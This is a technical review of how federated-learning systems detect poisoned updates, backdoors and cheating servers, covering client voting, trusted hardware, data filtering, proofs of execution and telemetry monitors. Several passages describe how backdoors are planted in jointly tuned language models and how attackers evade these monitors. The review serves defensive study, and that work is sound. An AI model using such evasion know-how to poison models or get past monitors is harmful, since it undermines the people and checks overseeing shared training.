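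A server that ran the same test on its own small data set also caught all of these attacks on CIFAR-10, but it wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean models, so the clients' data mainly reduced false alarms. The clients' data helped more with detection when the attacker knew the method and trained its model to pass the test on the attacker's own data. Against such attacks, the server alone missed a third in two of three settings. The clients alone missed 11 per cent in one setting and none in the other two, and the clients and server together missed none.

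#### How many past models a validator needs

The length of the history matters a great deal, and the best length depends on the task. The table shows the share of attacks that the clients' vote missed, for three splits of the data between clients and server.

| Length of history | Missed on CIFAR-10 | Missed on handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–10% |

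An operator can't know in advance whether 20 is the right number for a different model and would have to stage attacks to find out.

In BaFFLe's experiments, each validator needed 20 past models of 10 MB each, or about 200 MB. In the reference deployment, the 20 models total 800 MB and take 64 s to download. BaFFLe uses the clients that train in a round as its validators, so the total for 20 clients is 16,000 MB, slightly more than for all-against-all testing. Andreina and colleagues suggest compressing the models to a tenth of their size, which would reduce the total to 1,600 MB and the download time to 6.4 s.

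BaFFLe adds almost no overhead in a consortium, such as a group of hospitals, where the same clients take part in every round. Each client has already received every past model, and if it records its 20 error figures for each, it only has to test the newest one. The overhead is high on a fleet of phones where each device returns once in 50 rounds, because a validator needs the whole history every time. BaFFLe requires no special hardware or access to individual updates in either setting.

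#### Whether the vote holds up the round

The vote itself adds no waiting time. At the start of a round, each chosen client tests the current global model. If the model passes, the client trains on it without waiting for the other validators and sends its approval with its next update. The verdict on a model therefore arrives one round late, and a rejection also discards the training clients have done since.

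The client fetches and tests the history before it starts to train, so both steps delay training. Testing 21 models on 100 examples each takes about 11 s at the speed assumed for the server in earlier sections. With the uncompressed download, a phone would spend 75 s on the check before training for 60 s.

#### What lying validators can do

If it takes five objections from ten validators to reject a model, four liars cannot reject a clean one by themselves. But honest validators also make mistakes, especially if they have little data, and three liars need only two mistaken objections to reject a clean model. Liars can also protect a poisoned model by not objecting. If three do so, five of the seven honest validators must notice the attack. When attackers knew the method, up to half of the validators misjudged the model. From this, Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote can withstand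 about three liars in ten.

The votes reveal little, since each is a single yes or no, but the model history could reveal more. A validator can subtract each model from the next to get the average update for each of 20 consecutive rounds, which a client that takes part only occasionally would not normally see.

Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFLe against an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to an honest one, and the backdoor succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build its history, starting at round 100. Andreina and colleagues had switched it on after 10,000 rounds in one experiment and about 500 in another, because an immature model changes too much from round to round. The early start may explain some of the failure. The attack may also have left too few errors for the vote to detect, as Rieger and colleagues believe.

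### Examining every layer inside protected hardware (2022)

A neural network processes an input in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor without changing what some of the earlier layers compute, even if the final answer to an ordinary picture stays the same. In CrowdGuard, each client therefore receives every other client's model and runs its own examples through these models and the global model. It records the output of every layer and measures how far each client's model has moved from the global one.

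Honest models have moved too, so the validator uses its own model as a yardstick. If another model's distance is $d$ and its own is $d_0$, it calculates

$$h = \pm\left(\frac{d}{d_0} - 1\right)^2$$

with a minus sign if $d$ is smaller than $d_0$. Let the validator's own model have moved by 0.20, another honest model by 0.22 and a poisoned one by 0.36. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.8, and the scores are 0.01 and 0.64. Squaring has turned a moderate difference into a large one.

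The validator does this for every layer and class, using two distance measures, one for size and one for direction. For each measure, it reduces each model's scores to a single number along the line on which the models differ most. If none of the models is poisoned, these numbers should spread out similarly above and below the median. The validator checks this with three statistical tests and two rules for outliers. If they indicate a difference, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests the rest again. Repeating this lets it find several different backdoors in one round.

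In the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, where nine of 20 clients were malicious, CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and flagged no honest ones. It achieved the same result with 49 attackers among 100 clients, with ten clients that had no class in common, and with several types of backdoor. The only exception was the first training round of a randomly initialized model. CrowdGuard accepted all the updates in that round, but they did not implant the backdoor.

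These perfect scores warrant some caution because they come from two datasets of small images, and each client had 2,560 examples, more labelled data than many phones hold. The attackers adapted to CrowdGuard but could not test their models on the other clients' data. It is unclear whether the scores would carry over to language models or to validators with a few dozen examples.

#### Secret models, but not honest votes

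Sending every model to every client would normally be a serious privacy risk. CrowdGuard runs the tests in trusted execution environments so that a client's owner cannot read the models. The server also runs in one. Before sending any models, the clients and server check each other's code by attestation, which took 0.1 s. The models stay private only if the hardware resists side-channel attacks, which Rieger and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

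A malicious owner can feed false examples to the correct program, so the hardware does not guarantee honest validation. CrowdGuard therefore needs more than half of the clients to be honest, and even then a simple majority vote would be fragile. With 11 honest clients and nine malicious ones, all 11 must vote against a poisoned model to form a majority of the 20, so the model would be accepted if one of them misjudged it.

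The server avoids this by comparing the validators' complete lists of verdicts. Honest validators produce similar lists across all 20 models, so the server sorts the lists into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster, so one honest validator's mistake no longer decides the outcome.

#### The time it takes

Rieger and colleagues timed one client's check of 20 models on a server-class Intel processor. The protected environment was Intel's SGX.

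| Step | In SGX | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 0.1 s | – | – |
| Receiving the models | 4.0 s | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Running them on local data | 19.7 s | 10.5 s | 4.8 s |
| Calculating the layer scores | 5.5 s | 5.0 s | 5.1 s |
| Removing suspicious models | 0.1 s | 0.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Total | 29.5 s | 18.1 s | 12.8 s |

The protection thus added about 11 s, mostly because the models ran more slowly inside it. Receiving the models took 4 s in the laboratory, but in the reference deployment this step is a 760 MB download that takes 61 s. That brings the check to 86 s, even if the larger model takes no longer to run.

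Using fewer validators reduces traffic but weakens the guarantee. With five validators instead of 20, the added traffic falls from 15,200 to 3,800 MB, though each of the five still spends 86 s. If four of the 20 clients are attackers, a random panel of five has a malicious majority about 3 per cent of the time. This rises to 40 per cent if nine are attackers, as in the standard experiment. Rieger and colleagues intend the method mainly for consortia with powerful machines, where every client can serve as a validator. They reported that they were adding it to OpenFL, an open-source federated learning framework.

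### A detector that the clients choose together (2025)

*FIDELIS* uses no server, and the clients exchange everything through a blockchain. They first choose a shared detector, called the judge model. It is an isolation forest, which splits data at random points and treats an item as abnormal if a few splits separate it from the rest. Each client trains a candidate judge on a public data set, using the statistics on gradient changes described earlier. All clients then test every candidate, cast encrypted votes, and use the winner for the rest of the training. In each round, every client runs all updates through the judge, and an update enters the average only if more than half of the clients accept it.

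This design gives up the main advantage of client testing. Clients use their private data only to train the shared model. The judge is trained on public data, and clients also test the updates on public data, so an attacker can run the whole procedure in advance.

The election of the judge also has a flaw. Clients test each candidate on clean data and approve those that find nothing abnormal. This detects candidates that raise false alarms, but a candidate that accepts everything also passes. An attacker could submit such a candidate and win honest clients' votes.

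The experiments used pictures of cats and dogs, with 50 to 150 clients. A quarter of the clients were malicious and had relabelled dogs as cats in 35 per cent of their data. The judge detected 95 to 100 per cent of the poisoned updates for most of the training. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was mostly between 70 and 75 per cent. With recall that high, precision must have been about 54 to 62 per cent. Among 100 clients with 25 attackers, the judge would have rejected roughly 15 to 21 of the 75 honest updates along with nearly all the poisoned ones. The global model's accuracy still stayed above 98 per cent with up to 35 per cent of the clients malicious, but the model had already been trained on other pictures, and the task has only two classes.

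Every client sees every update, so the scheme offers no protection against other participants who try to extract training data. Clients sign their votes on updates, which helps identify a persistent liar but also exposes honest voters to retaliation. The time to create a judge grew in proportion to the number of clients, because each client simulates the training of the others to produce enough examples. Clients do this only once, but they test every update in every round.

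### What client testing adds to the reference deployment

The estimates assume 100 test examples per model, except the CrowdGuard estimate, which uses the measured times above. For the judge model, they include only the download.

| Design | Added traffic per round | Download per validator | Added round time | What a validator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sub-models, three validators each | 600 MB | 40 MB | 4 s | Averages of four updates |
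| BaFFLe, different phones each round | 16,000 MB | 800 MB | 75 s | 20 past global models |
| BaFFLe, same phones, models compressed to a tenth | 1,600 MB | 80 MB | 17 s | 20 past global models |
| BaFFLe, same 20 clients in every round | 0 | 0 | Under 1 s | Nothing new |
| CrowdGuard | 15,200 MB | 760 MB | 86 s | Every model, inside protected hardware |
| Judge model | 15,200 MB | 760 MB | More than 61 s | Every update |

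This testing mostly uses the clients' data, battery and processor time, while the operator gets most of the benefit. The added time also makes some slow phones miss the round's cut-off.

### Testing whether the server is honest

In the sub-model scheme and in BaFFLe, the server counts the votes, so a dishonest operator could ignore them. The operator could also do harm that no monitor at the server would report, so clients need their own tests to detect it.

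*Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies a server that sends most clients the honest average but sends a targeted client a model built only from that client's own updates. Over several rounds, this model memorises the client's data, which makes it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. The attack's success, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack, rose from 0.50 to 0.66 on satellite images and from 0.75 to 0.97 on medical images.

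To detect the manipulation, a client plants a harmless marker in its own contribution and checks for it in the model it gets back. Averaging many clients' updates should dilute the marker, while a model built only from the client's own updates preserves it. El Mestari and colleagues tried three kinds of marker.

The client can flip the labels of some training examples from its rarest class. It measures the model's accuracy on these false labels just before sending its update and again after receiving the new global model. If accuracy drops from 90 to 10 per cent, other clients' updates have corrected the error. If it drops only to 88 per cent, the server has probably used little besides this client's update.

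A second option is for the client to plant its own backdoor, such as a white patch linked to a certain label. The client then counts how often the returned model gives that label to test pictures with the patch. With ten classes and 50 test pictures, chance alone produces about five hits, and ten or more occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The client could therefore raise an alarm at ten hits, provided that honest averaging removes the backdoor completely.

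A client can also add a secret fingerprint $s$, a list of small numbers, to its update. To measure the fingerprint's strength in the returned update $G$, the client multiplies each number in $G$ by the matching number in $s$ and adds up the products, giving $\langle G, s\rangle$. With 20 equal clients, an honest average retains about a twentieth of the original strength, while an update built from this client's alone retains all of it.

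| Marker | Rounds to detection, one target | F1 score, one target | Rounds to detection, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1 | 0.68–1.00 | 1–10 |
| Own backdoor | 1–2 | 0.67–0.91 | 2–6 |
| Fingerprint | 1 | 0.80–1.00 | 8 on one data set, no detection on four |

These figures cover five data sets, with five clients when the server targeted one and seven when it targeted three. The paper's abstract gives F1 scores of up to 0.7, lower than many of the detailed results. A score near 0.7 would be poor, because the published rates imply that half of the test cases were attacks, and a client that raised an alarm every time would then score 0.67. On CIFAR-10, the flipped labels scored 0.68 because the test caught every attack but also flagged nearly every honest case. The fingerprint produced no errors on four of the five data sets, so it is clearly the best choice when the server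 targets a single client. When the server targets several, their updates dilute each other's fingerprints, and flipped labels work best.

The tests add no traffic, but they require the client to poison the shared model slightly. One testing client among 20 had no visible effect on accuracy. When ten clients tested at once and each flipped 35 per cent of its rarest class, accuracy on the medical images fell by about 2 percentage points. The tests also conflict with update inspection, because a server that runs Krum or a trimmed mean may mistake an honest client's marker for an attack and exclude the client. A client with very unusual data may wrongly flag an honest server, because no other client's updates counteract its marker.

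A server might also leave out a client's update. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) proposes a planted pattern to detect this, but interprets the result in the opposite way. If the server included the update, the global model should still respond to the pattern. To check for both kinds of cheating, a client would need a marker that remains weak but measurable after honest averaging, which becomes harder to achieve as the number of clients grows.

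Secure aggregation with pairwise masks already prevents the targeted attack, because the masks cancel only if the server adds up all the updates. El Mestari and colleagues therefore consider their tests unnecessary with this method. The tests remain useful with homomorphic encryption, as long as the clients decrypt the resulting model themselves, because the server can calculate with encrypted updates and so choose which ones to combine.

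Markers show how the server weighted a client's update, but not what the server did to the model afterwards. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Aggregator Cheats* that a server can add a backdoor to a jointly trained language model while barely changing its answers to ordinary questions. A client that checks only whether the model still answers its usual questions well is therefore unlikely to notice the backdoor.

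## Checking the data and the training code on the client's device

Poisoning enters through the data a client trains on or through the program that turns those data into an update. The monitors described so far look for its effects in updates, sums and models. An operator that can install software on the clients can check the data and the program directly, either by searching the training examples for poison or by making the device prove that it ran the agreed program on genuine data. These monitors are the most intrusive because they examine private data or take over part of the device's processor.

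### Discarding a client's most unusual examples

Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, combine a data check on the client with a reputation score at the server. Each client runs an isolation forest over its training examples, the same kind of detector that *FIDELIS* uses on updates. It gives each example $x$ a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the average number of random splits needed to separate the example from the rest, and $c$ is the typical number for a data set of that size. If $c$ is 10, an example that takes 4 splits scores 0.76 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. The client discards the examples with the highest scores and trains on the rest.

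The operator sets a fixed share of examples to discard, which was between 1 and 5 per cent in the tests. Even a client with clean data therefore loses its most unusual examples. If an attacker has relabelled 35 of every 100 examples, discarding 5 per cent leaves at least 30 of the relabelled ones.

With a 5 per cent cut, Anley and colleagues report a detection rate above 95 per cent and a false alarm rate below 3 per cent. With a 1 per cent cut, they report a detection rate of about 85 per cent and a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. These can't both be rates for individual examples in the same data, because the first results require more than 2 per cent of the examples to be poisoned and the second no more than about 1.2 per cent. They may be rates for the system as a whole.

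The server then compares each update with the coordinate-wise median and adjusts the client's reputation, which starts at 1:

$$R_k \leftarrow \alpha R_k + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance between client $k$'s update and the median, $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance in the round, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to past rounds. The server weights updates by reputation and ignores clients whose reputation is below a cut-off.

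Suppose five clients send 2, 3, 3, 4 and −5 for a single parameter. The median is 3, and the last client is furthest from it, so its reputation falls to 0.8 if $\alpha$ is 0.8. Its weight in that round falls only from 20 to 17 per cent, which hardly weakens a one-shot attack. With a cut-off of 0.5, the server excludes the client in the fourth round. The formula also gives the most distant client a score of zero for the round when nobody is attacking, so an honest client with unusual data can lose its reputation too.

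In the experiments, the model had to detect intrusions in three network traffic datasets. At least 100 clients took part in each round. The table gives the model's F1 score when 40 per cent of the clients were poisoned.

| Data set | Plain averaging | Krum | Reputation only | Reputation and data check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| BoT-IoT | 82.7% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
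| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 92.9% |

The data check improved on reputation alone by about 3 percentage points. On UNSW-NB15, a rival method that tests updates on trusted data at the server scored slightly higher, at 93.3 per cent.

In Anley and colleagues' BoT-IoT test, the data check and reputation together lengthened training from 60 to 88 minutes, although they argue that faster convergence offsets the extra computation. Training needed 40 rounds instead of 50, but each round took 2.2 minutes instead of 1.2. A round with reputation alone took 1.8 minutes, so the data check added about 24 seconds. A client whose data don't change could probably run the check once instead of in every round.

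The method adds no traffic if clients send only their updates. As described, however, the client's check also sends the flagged items and their scores to the server. If these items are raw examples, the client reveals its most unusual records, so an operator should leave this step out. The reputation score needs individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

### Comparing data summaries before training

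A client can also describe its data to the server once, before the first round. *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) presents Waffle, a method designed to find noisy and blurred data this way.

Each client computes the main directions in which its images vary and adds them into a single image-like summary, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the variation. It then passes the summary through a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of filters that measure how much detail the summary contains at different sizes and angles. Blurry or noisy images change these measurements because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. The client sends the server 16 numbers, which take up 64 bytes at 32 bits each.

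The server has already trained a detector on public images. It added noise or blur to about half of them, divided the images among fictitious clients and trained the detector to distinguish clean clients from the others. It now applies the detector to the real clients' summaries and excludes suspicious clients from training. Because the detector doesn't compare clients with each other, it can work even when most of them are malicious.

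Licciardi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients. Their published rates translate into these approximate numbers:

| Data set | Caught, of 40 attackers | Wrongly excluded, of 60 honest clients | Caught, of 90 attackers | Attackers left beside the 10 honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 23 | 1 | 44 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 1 | 75 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 2 | 61 | 29 |

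With 90 attackers, the detector excluded no honest client, but attackers still outnumbered honest clients among those that went on to train. A version that uses the Fourier transform, a simpler way of measuring detail, was much less reliable. On CIFAR-100 with 40 attackers, it excluded about 53 of the 60 honest clients.

The poisoning in these tests did little damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.3 per cent without attackers, 48.7 per cent with 40 attackers and no detector, and 49.6 per cent with Waffle. The honest clients' data also had nearly identical distributions, so the tests don't show how often Waffle would exclude an honest client whose camera takes different pictures. The summary doesn't use labels, so label flipping leaves it unchanged. Licciardi and colleagues leave backdoors and model poisoning to future work.

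The client's computation is reported as formulas instead of times. For 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the formula gives about 34 billion multiplications, which would take 18 s at the speed assumed for the server in earlier estimates. Images of 224 by 224 pixels would take three weeks, because the number of multiplications grows with the cube of the number of values in an image. A standard shortcut would reduce the three weeks to about 20 s by comparing the 500 images with each other instead of comparing every pair of pixels.

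### Filtering poisoned examples with help from other clients

Companies that tune a language model together may all be honest and still all hold poisoned data. They collect questions and answers from users or outside suppliers, and an attacker can slip poisoned examples into several collections at once. In Zhao, Hu and colleagues' *ProtegoFed* (2026), a backdoor began to appear when about 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Inspecting updates is a poor defence here because every client's update is computed partly from poisoned data. With Krum, the backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in 12 of 16 tests.

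ProtegoFed filters the examples before training starts. For each one, the client calculates the gradient of one matrix of 16,384 numbers in the last layer's adapter. A backdoor makes the model give the same answer to many different questions, and this simple rule leaves a recognisable pattern in the gradients. To make the pattern easier to detect, the client applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to separate gradual changes in a picture from fine detail. It then clusters the examples and treats the largest cluster as clean.

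That assumption fails if most of a client's examples are poisoned, so each client sends the server the centroid, or average, of its largest cluster. The server clusters these centroids, averages the largest group and sends the result back as a shared centroid. Each client adds it to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps the cluster that contains the shared centroid.

In the main experiments, 25 clients each had 10 per cent poisoned data. ProtegoFed found between 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples in 16 combinations of attack and data set, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. In the least accurate case, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean. With no poisoned data, filtering lowered the model's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

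In a harder test, two attackers each poisoned 70 per cent of the data at 30 per cent of the clients. ProtegoFed found 99 per cent of the poisoned examples with the shared centroid and 11 per cent without it. The shared centroid worked because the attackers used different triggers and answers, so the clean centroids still formed the largest group. A single attacker who poisoned all of those clients could probably have controlled the shared centroid.

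Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade the filter by linking one trigger to four different answers. Detection fell to 62 per cent, but the backdoor worked less than 1 per cent of the time even without a defence.

The whole procedure took 12.9 s, about 1 per cent of the training time, and it runs only once. Each client sends and receives one centroid, about 66 kB each way at 32 bits per number. For 20 clients this adds 2.6 MB, compared with 336 MB per round for exchanging the adapters in the earlier example. Clients that join later can use the existing centroid. Large datasets will take longer to process because the client computes a separate gradient for every example, and most of these tests gave each client only 200 examples.

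ProtegoFed and Waffle don't require access to individual model updates, so an operator can use either of them and then train with secure aggregation. Both also finish before the first round and add no overhead to later rounds. But phones collect new data every day, and a check run before training doesn't cover examples collected afterward.

A malicious client can skip these checks or fake their results. For example, it can calculate its 16 Waffle numbers from clean public images and then train on other data. When 40 per cent of ProtegoFed's clients were malicious and sent false centroids, the honest clients still found over 99 per cent of their own poisoned examples. But the malicious clients' updates kept the backdoor working 40 per cent of the time, until Zhao and colleagues added FreqFed, which inspects updates. Data checks are therefore most useful for honest clients with bad data, such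 as a company with poisoned customer conversations or a farm with a dirty lens.

### Proving which program ran, and on which data

To detect tampering on a compromised device, the server needs evidence that malware cannot forge. A proof of execution adds to basic attestation by showing that a function ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. Earlier proofs worked only for functions without outside inputs or stored data, but federated training needs the server's global model and the examples the device has collected. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) presents SLAPP, a system that supports both outside inputs and stored data. Its proofs are called "stateful" because they also cover the stored data.

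SLAPP uses TrustZone-M, a security feature of ARM's Cortex-M23 and M33 processors, which are built for small, cheap devices. TrustZone-M divides the processor into a secure part and an ordinary part, and software in the ordinary part can't read or change anything in the secure part. The secure part holds only the keys and a small checking program. The code that reads the sensor and trains the model runs in the ordinary part, which may also contain malware.

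Each operation follows these steps:

1. The server sends a signed request that names the function to run, its inputs and a number that rises with every request.
2. The secure part checks the signature and the number, so an attacker can't forge a request or replay an old one.
3. The secure part switches off interrupts, which stops other software from running in the middle of the operation. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the request and the entire ordinary program memory.
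4. The function starts in the ordinary part. Before it uses the stored examples, the secure part compares their hash with the one it saved after the last approved operation.
5. If the function adds or changes examples, the secure part saves the new hash.
6. When the function finishes, the secure part signs the hash from step 3 together with the output.
7. The server checks the signature against the program it expects and the output it received.

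The server uses this procedure to empty the device's data set, add each sensor reading, and then train on the readings and return the updated model. If malware inserts a false reading between two genuine ones, the hash in step 4 doesn't match and the secure part doesn't sign. If malware alters the model after training, the signature is no longer valid. SLAPP detected both kinds of tampering in simulated attacks.

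Within these limits, the result doesn't depend on how many clients are malicious or how much their data differ. The honest dialect speaker from the first section, whom an outlier filter discarded, would pass because the server never compares that client with the others. But the guarantee assumes that the approved function has no exploitable bugs, since an attacker who can take over the approved program while it runs doesn't have to change its code.

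#### Time, memory and traffic

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes used a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 kB of working memory. It collected 120 hourly readings of electricity use and trained a network of eight neurons to forecast demand. The training operation took 3.8 s, including 3.1 s for the training itself. Each reading took 0.68 s, nearly all of it spent hashing 256 kB of program memory. Collecting all the readings therefore took 82 s of processing over five days, far longer than the training operation.

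With larger data sets, the proof lengthened 23 s of local training by about 0.6 s, or 2.6 per cent. The checking program and its keys took up 17.4 kB of storage in the secure part, and running the program used 4.7 kB of memory there. The server could verify and combine the results from 500 clients in less than a second.

The choice of signature affects the running time more than the size of the data set does. An operation took 0.67 s with a secret key shared between device and server, about 1 s with an ordinary public-key signature and about 20 s with one designed to resist quantum computers. These signatures have standard sizes of 32 bytes, 64 bytes and 17 kB, so only the last would add noticeable traffic. However, the server has to send a new request for every reading, and the device has to be online to receive it.

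SLAPP is practical for sensors with very small models, but the reference deployment's 40 MB model is more than 150 times the size of the board's working memory. Phones use a different version of TrustZone, so a developer would have to adapt the design and time it again.

The server also needs to see the output to check the signature, which conflicts with ordinary secure aggregation. In principle, the proven function could include the masking step, so that the signature covers the masked update. Cryptographic proofs about hidden updates avoid the conflict and need no special processor, but they take far more computing time.

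### How large operators use trusted hardware

Large operators mostly use trusted hardware in the opposite direction, to prove to clients what code the server is running. Google started with analytics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025), from Google Research, described a system that finds new words typed on its Gboard keyboard. The guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (December 2025) still described analytics as the main production use and model training as a promising next step. By September 2026, Google was also training keyboard models this way, in the server-side system that Daly and colleagues describe.

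Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that a public log lists both the training program and the software that manages the decryption keys. This check protects the phone's owner from Google, but it doesn't stop a compromised phone from encrypting and uploading false sentences.

Because this design trains the model on the server, a client has no update to manipulate and can poison only its data. A data check could run on the protected servers, where a compromised phone can't fake the result. It could also compare examples from many phones, which a client-side check can't do without sending something off the device.

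Publishing the program would let attackers test their poison against the check in advance. Google's system lets an operator load private code only if it transforms each user's data separately. A filter that examines one user at a time could therefore stay secret, but one that compares users would probably have to be public. The program must also anonymise whatever it releases. It could drop suspicious examples, but naming the phone they came from would reveal something about its owner's data.

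In Intel's OpenFL framework, as Daly and colleagues describe it, clients train inside environments protected by Intel's SGX hardware, and the server verifies which code ran there before accepting an update. CrowdGuard also uses SGX, but mainly to keep the models secret from the clients that test them. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) tested Intel's newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with two models and three data sets. It concludes that the overhead is low enough for routine use. That makes client attestation realistic for hospitals or banks with recent servers.

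Smaller devices rarely get this protection. *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Cornell University ran for six months on New York research farms and for ten months with data from California weather stations. The clients were Raspberry Pi computers, and only the cloud server that combined their updates had trusted hardware, which added less than 2 per cent to the total training time. Lei and colleagues assume that farmers won't poison a model they rely on. This is reasonable as far as motives go, but it doesn't cover malware or broken sensors, and their threat model excludes physical tampering with farm devices.

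### Falsification before the data reach the device

Neither a data check nor a proof of execution can show that the recorded scene wasn't staged. Someone can hold a heater next to a thermometer or put a printed sign in front of a camera, and the approved program will accept the staged scene just as it accepts flipped labels. The electricity forecast avoids the label problem because its label is the meter's next reading.

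| What goes wrong | Data check on the client | Proof of execution |
|---|---|---|
| An honest client collects poisoned examples | Can remove them | Accepts them |
| Malware adds false records to the stored data | Malware can fake the result | Detects the change |
| Malware alters the update after training | Does not cover updates | Detects the change |
| Someone stages a scene or enters a false label | Detects it only if the data look unusual | Accepts it |
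| An attacker opens the device and tampers with the chip | The attacker can fake the result | Not covered |

An operator can combine the two checks by including the data check in the function whose execution is proven. SLAPP can prove the execution of any function that fits on the device, so the server could require evidence that an isolation forest ran before training, and malware could no longer skip the filter. A staged scene would still pass if it looked ordinary, so Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest adding robust averaging at the server to defend against physical attacks.

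### What it takes to deploy these checks

Data checks run on ordinary processors, although ProtegoFed needs machines that can train a language model. Proofs of execution need a suitable chip in every client, with keys installed at the factory or later by a secure procedure. If some devices lack the chip, the operator must either accept their updates without proof, in which case an attacker will use one of those devices, or refuse the updates and lose the data behind them. Lei and colleagues point out that farm data are so scarce and varied that every client's contribution matters.

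Battery life need not be a major obstacle. SLAPP's hourly readings take about 16 s of processing a day. At 30 milliwatts, a plausible figure for such a chip, that uses half a joule of the more than 2,000 joules in a coin cell. With the quantum-resistant signature, the same readings would take 8 minutes a day and drain the cell in less than six months. Neither estimate includes the radio, which has to receive a request for every reading and may well use more energy than the proof. Phones usually train while charging, so for them the extra processing time matters more than the energy.

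Switching off interrupts can be a bigger problem, because a device that trains for 23 s with interrupts off can't respond to anything else in that time. This is unacceptable for a controller with safety functions. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe an alternative that locks the relevant memory and leaves interrupts on.

Software updates create ongoing work for the operator. SLAPP's hash covers the whole ordinary program memory, so a change to an unrelated feature also changes the expected value. The server needs a reference copy of every approved version for every device model. If these copies are out of date, the server will reject honest devices that have just installed a security fix. A data check is easier to maintain, but the operator must retest it when a new camera or sensor changes what normal data look like.

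Owners also have to accept code that examines their private data. Lei and colleagues cite a survey in which 69 per cent of US farmers had privacy concerns about sharing data and 73 per cent did not trust private companies. Keeping the raw data on the device addresses only part of this concern, because the check still sends out a summary or leads to a verdict. Waffle's detector labels a client with blurred pictures "malicious", even if the cause is a dirty lens. Before asking for consent, an operator should explain what the code reads, what leaves the device and whether a bad result excludes the owner from training. AEPD and EDPS ask whether someone could extract personal information from updates. Operators should ask the same about a centroid or a list of 16 numbers.

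## Watching device behaviour instead of the model

An agent on the device collects telemetry, such as processor load and temperature, while the client trains, and the monitor looks for unusual changes in these readings. Telemetry doesn't require the private examples that data checks read or the special chip that proofs of execution need.

Monitoring device behaviour can reveal poisoning only if poisoned data change how the training runs. Kuchida expects poisoned examples to pull the model in conflicting directions, which would make the gradients noisier and slow convergence, so the device would work longer and get hotter. If that is right, an operator can detect poisoning and still use secure aggregation.

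There is much stronger evidence that telemetry can detect malware than that it can detect poisoned data. Malware is an extra program that uses its own processor time, while a poisoned picture passes through the same training program as a clean one.

### Background in malware detection

For years, security researchers have used device behaviour to find malicious software. Andromaly, an early system for Android phones that Kuchida cites, looked for signs of malware in processor use, battery consumption and network activity instead of searching for known malicious code.

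*ThermWare* (Garg, Shahid and colleagues, 2023) monitors a device with a thermal camera pointed at its circuit board, without an agent. The experiments used a BeagleBone Black, a single-board computer similar to a Raspberry Pi. Each chip warms up when a program uses it, and the flash storage chip warms up only when something writes a file, as ransomware does constantly. To detect file writes, the system selects the 3,000 pixels that vary most, uses an isolation forest to learn their normal values from a video of the idle board, and flags frames that don't fit.

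With a $500 camera, the first detector identified file writes of a few hundred kilobytes with about 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. With a $10,000 camera, it reached 90 per cent for writes of 500 kB or more. A second detector also used heat statistics from the other chips. When the board imitated an idle thermostat, this detector caught all ten runs of ransomware and all ten of a cryptocurrency miner. It had more difficulty with attacks that barely use the processor, such as scanning a network for open ports. Heat that lingered after the malware had stopped caused false alarms, and a program that works in short bursts could escape detection by letting the chips cool.

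Garg and colleagues tested malware and file writes, and they did not poison any training data. Kuchida's thesis is therefore wrong to cite their work as a demonstration that data poisoning during training causes abnormal heat patterns.

Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) provide a closer precedent in *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*. They used four Raspberry Pis that measure radio signals for ElectroSense, a crowdsourced monitoring network, and modified the sensor software to falsify its readings in eight ways. An agent counted 75 kinds of event in the processor, memory, file system, network and other parts of the system over 50 s periods. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, learned the patterns of normal event counts. The monitor raised an alarm when the reproduction error was unusually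 large.

It caught six of the eight attacks every time and correctly passed 96 to 100 per cent of the normal recordings. It detected the other two attacks only 0 to 6 per cent of the time. One kept sending the same outdated data, and the other copied one set of data into every affected part of the spectrum.

In the successful detections, the monitor picked up the activity of the code that falsified the readings. Three of the attacks add random noise to the readings, so the device draws more numbers from its random number generator. Copying and swapping data left traces in the file system. The false readings themselves may have left no trace. When someone smears a camera lens or flips labels before training starts, no such code runs during training for the monitor to detect.

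The experiment also showed how much normal behaviour depends on the hardware. An autoencoder trained only on Raspberry Pi 4 devices flagged every normal recording from a Raspberry Pi 3. Across Pi 4 models with different amounts of memory, it accepted at least 96 per cent of the normal recordings as normal.

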